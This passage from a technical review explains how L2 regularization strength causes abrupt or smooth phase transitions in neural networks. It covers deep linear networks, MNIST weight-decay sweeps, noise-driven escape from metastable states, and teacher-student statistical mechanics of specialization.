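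| 10 | 10β·\|w\|^(1/5) | 0.092 | 0.844 |

With ten layers, the best weight has shrunk by only a ninth from its unregularized value when it drops to zero. The metastable range also widens, and the learned solution remains a local minimum up to 2.9 times the β at which it ties with the zero solution. In a sweep of β over a very deep linear network, the weight itself would therefore give little warning of the jump, and the β at which it jumped would depend heavily on where training started.

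In the limit of infinite depth, the penalty on any non-zero weight grows without bound, so the network learns nothing unless β is exactly zero. Ziyin and Ueda prove that the minimal loss itself then jumps, which is a zeroth-order transition. The proof that the minimal loss is continuous assumes a finite number of layers, so it does not apply here.

Ziyin and Ueda also suggest a way to remove the state in which nothing is learned, which is to penalize the norm of the weights raised to the power m + 1 instead of 2. Near zero, this penalty is smaller than the reduction in error from learning, so learning lowers the total loss at any β. In their simulations, the zero solution was no longer the best one even at very high β, but it remained a saddle point, and training took a long time to leave it.

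### Features that vanish one after another

Most networks have many inputs and outputs, so a matrix replaces the single weight w. The matrix splits into independent features, each detecting one pattern in the inputs and producing one pattern in the outputs. A feature's strength is its singular value.

The penalty then acts on each feature separately. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, give the general rule that an L2 penalty on m layers equals mβ times the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/m. The architecture determines which features this rule applies to. For convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter across the input, *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) reports a penalty that favours using few frequencies.

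Ladewig and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions about the data, the whole loss splits into one term per feature:

κσ^(2m) − 2ησ^m + mβσ²

Here σ is the size of the feature in each layer, so σ^m is its end-to-end strength. η is the correlation between the feature's input and output patterns in the data, and κ is the average square of the inputs along the input pattern. With κ = 1 and m = 3, the expression is the same as for the single-weight network. Each feature therefore has its own threshold and vanishes independently of the others.

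Ladewig and colleagues illustrate this with three features whose correlations are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30, each with κ = 1. The formulas give these values.

| Correlation (η) | One hidden layer: feature vanishes at β = | Two hidden layers: tie at β = | Strength just below the tie | Learned state survives up to β = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.475 | 0.441 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.275 | 0.213 |
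| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.095 |

With one hidden layer, each feature's strength is η − β until it reaches zero, where η is its strength without regularization and β is the regularization strength. In an example with three features, the strengths are 0.85, 0.45 and 0.20 at β = 0.1, and 0.55, 0.15 and 0 at β = 0.4. Each feature weakens gradually, and the weakest reaches zero first. Counting the features in use would hide the gradual decline, because the count can fall only in whole steps.

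With two hidden layers, the weakest feature also disappears first, but abruptly. At β = 0.1, the strengths in the best network are about 0.84, 0.42 and 0. It has dropped the weakest feature entirely but uses the other two almost as much as a network with one hidden layer does. When the strongest feature disappears at β = 0.371, the error rises by 0.68 and the penalty term falls by the same amount.

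In deeper networks, this order also depends on the inputs' variance. With one hidden layer, the threshold is η regardless of κ. With two, the tie is at (η/2)^(4/3) / κ^(1/3), so if two features have the same correlation, the one that depends on higher-variance inputs vanishes first.

In a network with two hidden layers, each feature can be present or absent when β is below that feature's survival limit, but not every combination is stable. At β = 0.2, for example, there are three local minima: no features, the strongest feature alone, and the two strongest together. The strongest alone gives the lowest loss. A network with only the 0.55 feature is at a saddle point, because gradually replacing that feature with the 0.95 one lowers the loss.

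Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) independently reached the same classification in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. They classified every critical point for any number of layers, without assuming distinct correlations. For three weight layers, their condition gives the same limit of survival as above, 3(η/4)^(4/3). They also note that for two weight layers every local minimum is global, so a network with one hidden layer cannot get stuck in a suboptimal one.

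These landscapes are closely related to the plateaus that Saxe and colleagues saw during training. In a deep linear network without regularization, the solutions that use only the strongest few features are saddle points, and training slows near them before moving on. Ladewig and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers, even a weak penalty turns these saddle points into local minima. During a sweep over β, a network can therefore get stuck in a state that it would only pass through if trained without a penalty.

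Hundreds of features could vanish abruptly, one by one, while the total error changes almost smoothly, as with the skills in Zhao's model. The total error shows a clear break only when a very important feature vanishes or when several features vanish at nearly the same β.

Linear networks are limited as models of a change in mechanism. When a feature vanishes, the network's outputs also change. For a given set of features and strengths, the networks that minimize the loss differ only by rotations of their hidden layers, which leave the loss unchanged, so a linear network has no equivalent of the choice between a lookup table and a trigonometric circuit.

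### Slow training at a second-order threshold

A single equation explains why training slows down near a second-order threshold, an effect that physicists call critical slowing down. For one hidden layer and κ = 1, Ladewig and colleagues' equation for the size of a feature in each layer is

dσ/dt = 2(η − β)σ − 2σ³

where t is training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. When β is above η, the first term makes σ decay exponentially at a rate of 2(β − η). This rate falls to zero at the threshold. Only the cubic term is left there, and the solution is

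σ(t) = σ(0) / √(1 + 4t · σ(0)²)

After a long time, this becomes the 1/√t decay mentioned earlier. The end-to-end strength is σ² in this case, so it falls as 1/t.

Just above the threshold, at β = η + 0.1, a small feature shrinks tenfold every 11.5 units of time. At the threshold, β = η, a feature that starts at σ = 1 is still at about 0.05 after 100 units and takes 10,000 units to reach 0.005. Any sweep with a fixed training time therefore leaves some of the feature in place just above the threshold, so the kink looks rounded.

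Training does not slow in this way at a first-order transition, where the learned solution and the zero solution have equal loss. With two hidden layers, the loss curves upwards around both solutions at that point, so training settles into either one at an ordinary speed. The curvature around the learned solution reaches zero only at the regularization strength beyond which that solution no longer exists.

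### Posterior collapse

Ziyin and Ueda connect the zero solution to posterior collapse, a known failure in Bayesian deep learning. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before any data is observed, and updates it to a posterior. In posterior collapse, the posterior equals the prior, so the model has learned nothing from the data.

An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the regularized loss is then the negative log posterior, up to a constant. Above the threshold, the most probable weights after seeing the data are still all zero, as they were under the prior. On this account, posterior collapse happens when the prior outweighs the evidence, and only in models with at least one hidden layer, since linear regression has no such threshold. Ziyin and Ueda conclude that a Gaussian prior on the weights is a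 poor choice for deep networks.

Posterior collapse in practice differs somewhat from the collapse in deep linear networks. The term is most often used for variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few random internal variables and then reconstruct it. There, the internal variables, rather than the weights, fall back to their prior. Ziyin and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Ziyin that traced the collapse in a two-layer autoencoder to regularizing the average values of these variables too strongly. The same competition between signal and penalty may well occur in variational autoencoders, but the theorems on deep linear networks do not prove that it does.

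### Assumptions behind the exact thresholds

The formulas for the cascade require what Ladewig and colleagues call aligned covariances, meaning that the directions in which the inputs vary independently of one another coincide with the input patterns of the features. This is always true when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but it is rarely true of real data.

Without alignment, the loss no longer splits into one term per feature. For one hidden layer, the last feature still vanishes when β equals the largest correlation, but the other thresholds have no known exact formula. Between two thresholds, the network changes smoothly, because the features' input and output patterns rotate gradually as β varies. Ladewig and colleagues expect the same cascade in this case but have no proof of it. Earlier simulations support their expectation.

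The formulas also assume unlimited data, because chance correlations in a finite sample disrupt the alignment and shift the thresholds. The hidden layers must be at least as wide as the input and the output so that they can represent all the features.

Finally, the theory of the cascade leaves out noise, which can free a network from a local minimum. In the simplest physical models, noise can move a system between minima in either direction, but this isn't always true of networks. Wang and Jacot proved that when a network is trained to fill in missing entries of a matrix with weak regularization and a small learning rate, it can jump to a solution with fewer features but has no chance of jumping back.

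## Sweeps in trained non-linear networks

The exact formulas for linear networks have no counterpart for non-linear ones, so researchers have to train non-linear networks at many values of β and look for abrupt changes. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner did this in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, using a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits.

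### A classifier that forgets digits in steps

The network takes the 784 pixels of an image as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid units each, and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. It has about 118,000 weights. The error is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) over the images, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. A network that gives every digit a probability of one tenth, whatever the image, has an error of ln 10, or about 2.3.

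Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner first trained the network without regularization, then increased β in an annealed sweep, training at each value until the network stopped improving. The error rose in five large steps. At each step the weights jumped closer to the origin, and the network lost the ability to recognize either a single digit or several at once. They found further, smaller transitions when they examined the curves more closely.

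Three networks with different weights at β = 0 had the same curves of error against β and of error against distance from the origin. The paper concludes that the landscape consists of nested shells around the origin, each with its own level of accuracy. The matching curves are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because swapping the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, changes neither the output nor the squared norm. Every solution therefore has an enormous number of copies at the same distance from the origin, and the three networks may have been such copies at β = 0 or become so as β rose.

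Weight decay could cause an abrupt change simply by altering how fast the network learns, so varying the learning rate is a more informative check. Raising the rate from 0.0015 to 0.015 did not move the transitions.

Accuracy alone is enough to detect these transitions, because the network can do less after each one. Nobody tested whether it still recognizes the remaining digits in the same way. The sweep is good evidence that abilities can vanish abruptly as β rises, but provides no evidence about switches between mechanisms that score equally well.

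### Why the network jumps

At a minimum of the loss, the slopes of the penalty and the error cancel, and the loss curves upwards in every direction. The L2 penalty adds 2β to the curvature in each direction. (The paper's formula adds only β, which does not affect the argument.) A network can therefore settle at a point where the error curves downwards, if that downward curvature is weaker than 2β.

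As β rises, the penalty pulls the network out of its low-error basin towards the origin. Along this path the error climbs and then levels off onto a higher plateau, with negative curvature where it levels off. A saddle point of the loss separates the minimum in the basin from the one on the plateau. The network jumps when the saddle point meets the minimum that the network occupies, because that minimum then disappears. The formulas for linear networks agree with this account. In the single-weight network with three layers, the learned solution disappears exactly where the curvature of the error, along the line towards the origin, equals −2β.

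This point comes at a larger β than the tie between the two solutions. The paper also gives a formula for the tie, based on the slope of the error at the network's position. But the formula only restates the condition that the two slopes cancel, so for any fully trained network it returns the β used to train it.

The loss should show whether a network moves at the tie or later. The minimal loss cannot jump, but a network that stays in its old solution past the tie has a higher loss than necessary, and its loss drops when it moves. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.95, the drop would be about 0.11. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner report their five transitions in both the loss and the error. If the loss itself jumps at these transitions, and not just its slope, the digit classifier moved late too.

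The direct evidence for a saddle point comes from the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in independent directions. To get close to the fourth transition, the researchers changed the penalty so that it pulled the weights towards a point between the networks from just before and just after that transition, instead of towards the origin. Of the fifty largest eigenvalues, nine were well above zero and most of the others stayed close to it, but the fiftieth fell clearly below zero as the network neared the transition. This fits the account, but it covers only one of the five transitions. For the loss to have a saddle point, a curvature of the error must also be below −2β, not just below zero.

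The researchers also used the movable penalty on networks with equal scores that they had trained separately without regularization, pulling them towards the weights of one of the others. A β of around one millionth was enough, and the error changed by only about a hundredth of its maximum along the way. Networks with quite different weights can thus lie on one path along which the error barely changes. If they also use different mechanisms, a network could change gradually from one mechanism to another without any transition in the error.

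### Curvature change points

Ersoy and Wiesner proposed in 2025 that each transition coincides with a sudden change in the curvature of the error surface. They trained small sigmoid networks to predict one number from two others that were strongly correlated with it, and raised β in an annealed sweep. At each β they calculated two measures of curvature at the network's position on the surface. The Gauss–Kronecker curvature is the product of the curvatures in all independent directions. The scalar curvature is the sum of the products of all pairs of these curvatures, so it is zero for a surface that bends in only one direction, like a rolled sheet of paper.

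The error and the distance from the origin changed continuously in the network with one hidden layer but jumped in the network with two. (The abstract of the paper's first version reverses the two cases.) Both measures of curvature changed clearly at the transition in each network. When the networks had to predict two numbers instead of one, there was another transition, where the curvature also changed. On MNIST, the study found the point at which learning begins and four further transitions, but did not examine what the network lost at each.

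Curvature changing at the same point as a transition does not establish that it causes the transition. Ersoy and Wiesner measured curvature at the point the network had reached, so a network that jumps to a distant point will almost always show a jump in curvature, whatever made it move. The Gauss–Kronecker curvature also has a numerical problem. It is a product of the curvatures in different directions, and networks have many directions with no curvature, which would make the product zero. The calculation therefore leaves out every eigenvalue of the Hessian below 10⁻¹⁰. When a single eigenvalue crosses that cutoff, the product changes by a factor of about ten billion, even if the surface has hardly changed. Curvature that starts to change before the network jumps, as in the later measurements near the fourth MNIST transition, is better evidence of causation.

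### The limit at weak regularization

Ladewig and colleagues used the weights from the MNIST sweep to check how far the theory of linear networks applies to the digit classifier. In a regularized linear network, every layer has the same rank (the number of non-zero singular values), and the rank drops by one whenever a feature vanishes. Few singular values are exactly zero in a non-linear network, so the researchers calculated an effective rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix makes substantial use of.

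Under strong regularization, the classifier behaved much like a linear network, with an effective rank that was similar in all layers and jumped at the transitions. Below a β of roughly 0.02, the layers' effective ranks diverged and the singular values no longer showed sudden onsets. Ladewig and colleagues interpret this range as the regime in which the network is effectively non-linear. A small tanh network trained on data best fit by a linear function stayed close to the linear predictions.

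The linear theory could explain the smoothness, but not why the layers' effective ranks diverge, since the layers of a regularized linear network always have the same effective rank. The theory predicts that weak features vanish at small β and in small jumps. For two hidden layers, a feature that vanishes at β = 0.02 has a correlation of only about 0.11 and loses about 0.05 in strength, so many such features together could look like a smooth decline.

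The limit of 0.02 matters because much regularization in practice is weaker. For example, language models are typically trained with AdamW at a weight decay of 0.1. With fixed divisors, this corresponds to an L2 penalty on each weight, with β equal to half the decay times that weight's divisor. If the divisor is 0.001, β is 0.00005, or 400 times below the limit. This comparison is rough, because β is meaningful only relative to the size of the error, and the limit comes from one small network on one dataset.

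The best-understood transitions therefore occur at penalties strong enough to make a classifier stop recognizing digits, which developers have good reason to avoid. At weaker penalties, the linear theory does not predict thresholds, but it cannot rule them out. Singular values are the natural order parameters for a linear network, but a non-linear network could reorganize its circuits while every singular value changes smoothly.

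### A threshold in the course of training

A sweep can also show an abrupt change unrelated to which solution is best. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the sharpness of the error, which is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian.

Sharpness limits how large a training step can be. In a direction with curvature S, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. During training, sharpness typically rises to this limit and then hovers around it, a state called the edge of stability. An L2 penalty adds 2β to the curvature, so it should lower the level around which sharpness hovers by only 2β.

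Saether and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a separate run at each of 20 weight decay strengths. They used a learning rate of 0.02, which puts the sharpness limit at 100. The sharpness settled near 100 up to a critical weight decay strength, and at lower and lower levels beyond it. At β = 0.01, it settled at about 80 instead of the expected 99.98, and six random seeds gave consistent results. In convolutional networks, the sharpness still reached the limit, and weight decay only damped the oscillations around it.

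The proposed explanation is a balance between two rates. Reducing the error tends to raise the sharpness at some rate α. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards the origin, which changes the sharpness at a rate of −2β(θ · ∇S), where ∇S is the direction in which sharpness grows fastest. Sharpening stops roughly when

2β(θ · ∇S) = α

In the fully connected networks, strong weight decay produced this balance before sharpness reached its usual limit. In the convolutional networks, the effect of weight decay remained too weak to produce it while sharpness was rising.

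Saether and colleagues call this a phase transition. The level falls gradually beyond the critical strength, so it looks more like a second-order transition than a jump, but 20 settings at one network size are too few to distinguish a kink from a crossover. They measured curvature rather than the network's mechanism. Performance on new images did not suffer, and there is no sign that the best solution changes at that point. The result is mainly a warning about kinks found in sweeps at weak regularization. Because the limit on sharpness depends on the learning rate, a kink of this kind should move when the learning rate changes, whereas the MNIST transitions did not move.

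### Sweeping back towards weak regularization

The MNIST sweep went only from weak regularization to strong. A sweep in the opposite direction would probably give different results, because a network with two hidden layers has a local minimum at which its output doesn't depend on its input, however small β is. For smooth activation functions, the reason is the same as in linear networks. When all weights are small, they increase the penalty more than they reduce the error. Without noise, a network that starts at this minimum would stay there no matter how far β fell.

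However, the barrier around this state shrinks quickly as β decreases. In the three-layer single-weight network, it is about β³/η² for a small β and a feature with correlation η, so halving β makes it eight times lower. Even a slight disturbance might then free the network, but researchers disagree about whether the noise of ordinary training can provide it.

#### One-way jumps

In the matrix-completion networks of Wang and Jacot, training noise cannot restore a feature that has become small enough in every layer. Each training step uses one known entry of the matrix, drawn at random. The gradient of the error with respect to one layer's share of a feature is proportional to the product of the other layers' shares. With three layers and shares of size s, even the most unusual entry can increase a share only by an amount of order s², while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to s. As s falls,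 the noise therefore shrinks faster than the effect of weight decay, and a small enough feature decays regardless of which entries are drawn.

Jumps in the other direction can happen when training happens to draw entries from the same few columns of the matrix for a long time. Weight decay then erases the other columns because nothing sustains them. Wang and Jacot proved that this eventually happens with probability one, but they note that the wait can be extremely long. Their proof also assumes that entries are drawn independently at each step. Most training instead goes through the data in shuffled order, so every entry comes up once per pass and long runs from a few columns are less likely.

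In one of Wang and Jacot's experiments, a network had to complete a two-by-two matrix with 1 in both diagonal positions and 0.25 in the lower left. If the missing entry is 4, the top row is four times the bottom row, and a single feature is enough. A small number there fits the known entries just as well but requires two features. With β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, a network with three weight layers jumped from two features to one after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot also copied the network at different times and trained each copy further at β = 0.001. Copies made before the jump filled in the wrong value, while those made after it filled in the right one. Since all the copies finished training at the same β, the difference came entirely from their earlier training.

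Deeper networks were more likely to make such jumps. On a harder version of the task, all five networks with four weight layers jumped during the first 5,000 steps, while none of the five with three weight layers did.

#### Escape by noise

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, report jumps in the direction that Wang and Jacot rule out, from fewer features to more. They treat training noise like heat. A network in a local minimum receives random kicks, and sooner or later a run of kicks carries it over the barrier. The average waiting time τ then follows the same law as many chemical reactions:

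ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

Here ΔE is the height of the barrier, and the noise level T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (the number of examples used in each step). The logarithm of the waiting time should therefore increase linearly with batch size divided by learning rate.

They tested this on linear networks with three weight layers and two features, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8. Networks with fresh random weights learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. Networks that started with only the stronger feature took about 5,500 passes to acquire the weaker one, and networks that started with neither took more than 10,000. In further runs at five learning rates, the logarithm of the waiting time fitted the predicted line closely (R² = 0.991). The batch size was 64 throughout, so the predicted effect of batch size remains untested.

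The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculated a barrier of only 0.003 along the lowest path between the two states. They attribute the fiftyfold gap to the shape of the landscape in the network's 170 dimensions. Their formula does not support this, because its correction for shape is proportional to T. Dividing the correction by T leaves a constant, which shifts the line without changing its slope. The 0.003 figure also looks too low, because their loss formula gives a barrier of nearly 0.03 for the stated values of β = 0.32 and a correlation of 0.8.

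The value of β presents a further difficulty. For a feature with a correlation of 0.8, the tie is at β ≈ 0.295, so at β = 0.32 the network with only the stronger feature is already the best one and cannot be trapped in an inferior state. The caption of the figure showing the escapes instead gives β as 0.03, where the best solution would include both features.

The two papers disagree about the nature of the noise. The analogy with heat assumes that noise keeps disturbing a feature after it has vanished, but Wang and Jacot show that the noise fades with the feature, and they reject the analogy for that reason. This is not a formal contradiction, because their theorem covers a different task and holds only for weak regularization and small learning rates. Wang and Jacot's argument is more convincing for linear networks, since it follows directly from how the layers multiply. For non-linear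 networks, Ersoy and Wiesner argue only by analogy. Runs that vary the batch size and record the strength of the missing feature before each escape could settle the disagreement about noise.

### What each kind of sweep can establish

An upward annealed sweep overstates the range of β over which a solution is best, unless noise or large training steps push the network out of that solution early. A fresh sweep tends to understate the range, because new networks can fall into the state that ignores the input.

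The two sweeps together can be used to estimate the β at which the tie occurs. Near a break, one can plot E + βR against β for the best annealed network and the best fresh network, and find where the two straight lines cross. The crossing is approximate because both networks would change slightly if they were trained at the new β.

The tests for an abrupt change have so far had only partial use on non-linear networks.

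| Test | MNIST classifier | Regression, two hidden layers | Sharpness, fully connected networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer grid of β | No systematic test; a closer look shows more small steps | No systematic test | 20 values, too few to identify a kink |
| Many seeds | Three annealed networks with the same curve | Useful and trivial solutions at the same β | Six seeds at one β, with the same level |
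| Sweeps up and down | Up only | Up only; fresh networks fail at a lower β | Fresh networks only |
| Larger systems | One size | More overlap between outcomes with fewer than 15 units per layer | One size |

The regression networks come closest to showing a first-order transition. They change abruptly and end in two distinct states near the threshold, and which state they reach depends on where they start. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) called this hysteresis, although they compared annealed networks with fresh ones and never swept β back down. The MNIST classifier also changes abruptly, but it was tested with only three annealed networks, so we can't tell whether fresh ones would split into two groups at the same β. Training a few dozen fresh networks on either side of one of the five transitions would answer that. Comparing their hidden units would also show whether a network that has forgotten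 one digit still recognizes the others in the same way.

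## Weight decay in the statistical mechanics of learning

The previous section described how noise can free a network from an inferior solution. Noise can also change which kind of solution is most likely. If far more settings of the weights give one kind of solution than another, a noisy network may end up with the more common kind even if that kind has higher loss. Physicists have used statistical mechanics, which accounts for this effect, to calculate thresholds in non-linear networks, and some of these thresholds depend on weight decay.

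### Students, teachers and overlaps

Elizabeth Gardner laid the foundations of the statistical mechanics of learning in 1988, when she calculated how many random examples a single-layer network can store. In 1992, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby set out a general theory of networks that learn a rule from examples.

Most of this work uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed weights and labels random inputs. The student, usually a network of the same shape, trains on those labels. Because the teacher's weights are the correct answer, a researcher can measure how much of the teacher's rule the student has found, as well as how well it scores.

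The theory assumes that training is noisy and lasts long enough to reach thermal equilibrium. The probability of any setting of the weights then follows the exponential formula used earlier, here exp(−nL/T), where L is the regularized loss, n the number of examples and T the noise level, or temperature. The starting weights no longer matter. (With a squared error, this distribution is also a Bayesian posterior, which links it to singular learning theory.)

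Theorists can describe a network with a few overlaps between weight vectors instead of tracking every weight. For a student with a single hidden unit and d inputs, if d is large and the inputs are random, the average error depends only on two numbers, q and r. The first, q, is the squared length of the student's weight vector relative to the teacher's. The second, r, is the overlap between the two vectors, which is 1 when the student copies the teacher exactly and 0 when the vectors are perpendicular. With K hidden units there is an overlap for every pair of units, but theorists usually assume that all units behave alike, which leaves only a few numbers.

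### Energy against entropy

*Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* (Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, 1999) applied this approach to students whose weight vectors could grow to any length. Earlier studies of the same networks had fixed these vectors at the teacher's length, which gives the student information it would not have in practice.

For one hidden unit, the equilibrium state minimizes a free energy:

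F = aε + bq − s

Here ε is the error on new inputs, and s is the entropy, which measures how many weight vectors share the same q and r. The data load a = n/(Td) measures the amount of data relative to the noise and the number of weights. The scaled decay b = nβ/T measures the regularization strength relative to the noise. The energy terms, aε and bq, favour accurate students with short weight vectors. The entropy favours the values of q and r shared by the most weight vectors.

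The entropy has a simple geometric form. Once q and r are fixed, the part of the student's weight vector that is perpendicular to the teacher's can point in any direction, but its squared length must be proportional to q − r². The possible vectors form a sphere in d − 1 dimensions. The sphere's surface grows roughly as its radius to the power d, so the entropy per input is

s = ½ ln(q − r²)

Without weight decay, the entropy term outweighs the error. Doubling the length of a student's weight vector without changing its direction raises the entropy by ln 2 per input, which for 100 inputs means about 10³⁰ times as many weight vectors. The error cannot rise enough to compensate, because the hidden unit's output is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Ahr and colleagues conclude that the student's weights grow without limit at equilibrium.

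Weight decay stops this growth. With no data and zero overlap, the free energy is bq − ½ ln q, where b is the scaled decay and q is the ratio of the student's squared length to the teacher's. The free energy is lowest at q = 1/(2b), which is 500 when b = 0.001.

### A jump that stronger decay removes

Ahr and colleagues kept the scaled decay at 0.001 and increased the data load. At first only one state exists, with very long weights and a high error. At a load of 12 a second state appears, with short weights and a low error. It becomes the best state at a load of about 15. The state with long weights remains metastable until about 21.6 and then disappears.

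Their formulas show what balances at the tie:

| At the tie | Long state | Short state |
|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the teacher | 18 | 1.6 |
| Error, ε | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Error term, aε | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| Penalty term, bq | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Entropy term, −s | −1.76 | 0.53 |
| Free energy, F | 1.22 | 1.22 |

Both students point in nearly the same direction as the teacher, with the cosine of the angle about 0.95 in the long state and 0.93 in the short one. But a hidden unit with very long weights is almost a switch, with an output close to −1 or 1 for nearly every input, while one with short weights has a graded output, as the teacher does.

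The long state has both the larger error and the larger penalty, so without noise it could never be the best solution. Noise can favor it only because far more weight vectors belong to it. The transition therefore differs in kind from the jumps in deep linear networks, which do not require noise but do require at least three layers of weights. Here a single hidden unit is enough, but its output must be bounded. Ahr and colleagues note that earlier work on a linear unit found no such transition, because the error of a linear unit keeps growing with the length of its weights.

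They also simulated a student with 100 inputs at T = 5, where a load of 15 corresponds to 7,500 examples. Over a range of loads, the student stayed in the long or the short state depending on where it started, as the theory predicts.

When the scaled decay is 0.006 or more, the jump disappears and the student's weights still shrink as data accumulates, but smoothly. Weight decay can thus determine whether a change caused by something else, in this case more data, is abrupt or smooth.

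Weight decay plays the same role here as pressure does when water boils. At ordinary pressure, heating water makes its density drop suddenly as it turns to steam. Above about 218 atmospheres, water has no boiling point and its density falls smoothly. The boiling points form a line on a plot of temperature against pressure, and the line stops at an end point. The points where the long and short states tie form a similar line on a plot of data load against scaled decay, ending somewhere below a scaled decay of 0.006.

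A sweep over β at a fixed amount of data can cross this line. At a load of 14, for example, the formulas give the long state as the best one when the scaled decay is 0.001 and the short state when it is 0.002. As β rises between these values, the best state jumps from long to short and its error falls from about 0.17 to about 0.05. Stronger regularization can lower the training error of the best solution here because the penalty counteracts the entropy that was keeping the student in a bad state. This can never happen in a noise-free network.

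The student could also move from the long state to the short state without a jump, by a path that goes around the end point. One could raise the decay above 0.006, add data, and then lower the decay again. Whether the change between the two states is abrupt or smooth therefore depends on the path.

These results hold in a limit where both the noise and the number of examples per weight are very large. In this limit, the training error equals the error on new data, so the theory cannot describe a student that memorizes its examples.

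### Specialization

A student with several hidden units can also change by specializing. When data is scarce, every hidden unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit, so all the hidden units do the same averaged job. With enough data, each hidden unit aligns with a different teacher unit. This specialization is closer to a change of mechanism than the jump in length is, because it changes how the units divide the work.

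Ahr and colleagues treat the two changes as independent, since one concerns the length of the weight vectors and the other their direction. For networks with very many hidden units and a scaled decay of 0.0001, the best state switches from long to short weights at a load of about 22, while the units remain unspecialized. The specialized state becomes the best only at about 88, and even then the unspecialized state remains metastable. With three hidden units and a decay of 0.001, they find first-order transitions to specialization among both the long and the short states. They report only one decay strength for each of these larger networks, so it is unclear how decay affects the order of the specialization transition.

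Unlike the jump in length, the onset of specialization cannot become a smooth crossover. The usual order parameter for specialization is the difference between a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and its overlap with the others. In the unspecialized phase of a very large network, this difference is exactly zero. A quantity that is exactly zero over a whole range can become nonzero only through a jump or a kink, so changing a training setting could at most replace a jump with a kink.

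#### The activation function matters

Whether specialization begins with a jump or a kink depends on the activation function, the non-linear function each hidden unit applies. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) compared S-shaped functions with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks with more than three S-shaped units specialized abruptly, and specialized states coexisted with poor ones even for very large training sets. ReLU networks of every size specialized continuously.

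Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, reached the same result for ReLU at every noise level, with a more exact calculation for networks with many hidden units. Specialization starts when the number of examples per weight reaches

2πT + 0.57

so at T = 0.1 a student needs about 1.2 examples per weight. Just above this threshold, the order parameter has the square-root shape of a second-order transition. The error on new data falls in a straight line from its plateau of 0.09.

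Their students had weight vectors of fixed length, however. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, let the length vary under weight decay (an L2 penalty). They also found a continuous transition for ReLU at noise level T = 0.1, but it became a jump as the noise went to zero. For S-shaped units, the transition was a jump in both cases. Letting the length vary may explain why the two papers disagree about ReLU at low noise, though neither paper tests this.

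#### Memorization as a third phase

At low noise, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found a third kind of solution, which they call memorization. The student's hidden units take on different roles, and these roles are the same across independently trained students but do not correspond to the teacher's units. Such a student fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones.

They then mapped which phase is best for each combination of regularization strength and amount of data, using S-shaped units and no training noise. When data is scarce, strong decay keeps the student unspecialized, while weak decay lets it memorize. With more data, a specialized phase appears at intermediate strengths, where the decay is weak enough for the units to align with the teacher but strong enough to prevent memorization. In this range of data, gradually weakening the regularization could take the student from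 unspecialized to specialized and then to memorizing.

As a result, the best regularization strength changes discontinuously with the amount of data. Below a certain amount, strong decay gives the lowest error on new inputs. Once there is enough data for specialization, the best value drops sharply. Weight decay tuned on a small dataset could therefore put the network in the wrong phase when reused on a larger one.

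Real training can require far more data than these thresholds. In runs with ten hidden units, 500 inputs and a weak penalty, gradient descent from random starting weights reached the specialized solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight with ReLU units and 2.5 with S-shaped units. According to the calculation, that solution was already the best one with considerably less data. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues used a single dataset for these runs, so the exact figures could vary.

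### Neurons that change one at a time

In the cases discussed so far, all the hidden units change together. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) describes networks in which only some of them change.

The first teacher computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a smaller cubic term. The student has one hidden layer of neurons with S-shaped activation functions, and the cubic term makes its task hard. The only number that matters for each neuron is the overlap between its weights and the teacher's. The negative log probability of this overlap is a function of the overlap multiplied by d, the number of inputs. Below the threshold, this function is lowest at zero, so every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At the threshold, two more minima, at overlaps of about 1 and −1, become equally low. Because d is large, overlaps between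 these minima are extremely rare, so a neuron either has the teacher's feature or lacks it.

Only some of the neurons switch at this point, because each neuron that acquires the feature makes it less useful to the rest. A neuron benefits from the feature only while the network's outputs still differ from the teacher's. If too many neurons switched, little error would be left to correct, and the feature would no longer be worth the larger weights it requires. The share of neurons with the feature therefore settles at the level where having it and lacking it are equally good.

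Rubin and colleagues compare this to water vapour in a shrinking container. As the volume falls, the pressure rises until droplets form. A growing fraction of the vapour then turns to liquid while the two forms stay in balance, which physicists call a mixed phase. The vapour doesn't all condense at once because the pressure would then drop too far for the droplets to last. In the network, the neurons with the feature correspond to the droplets.

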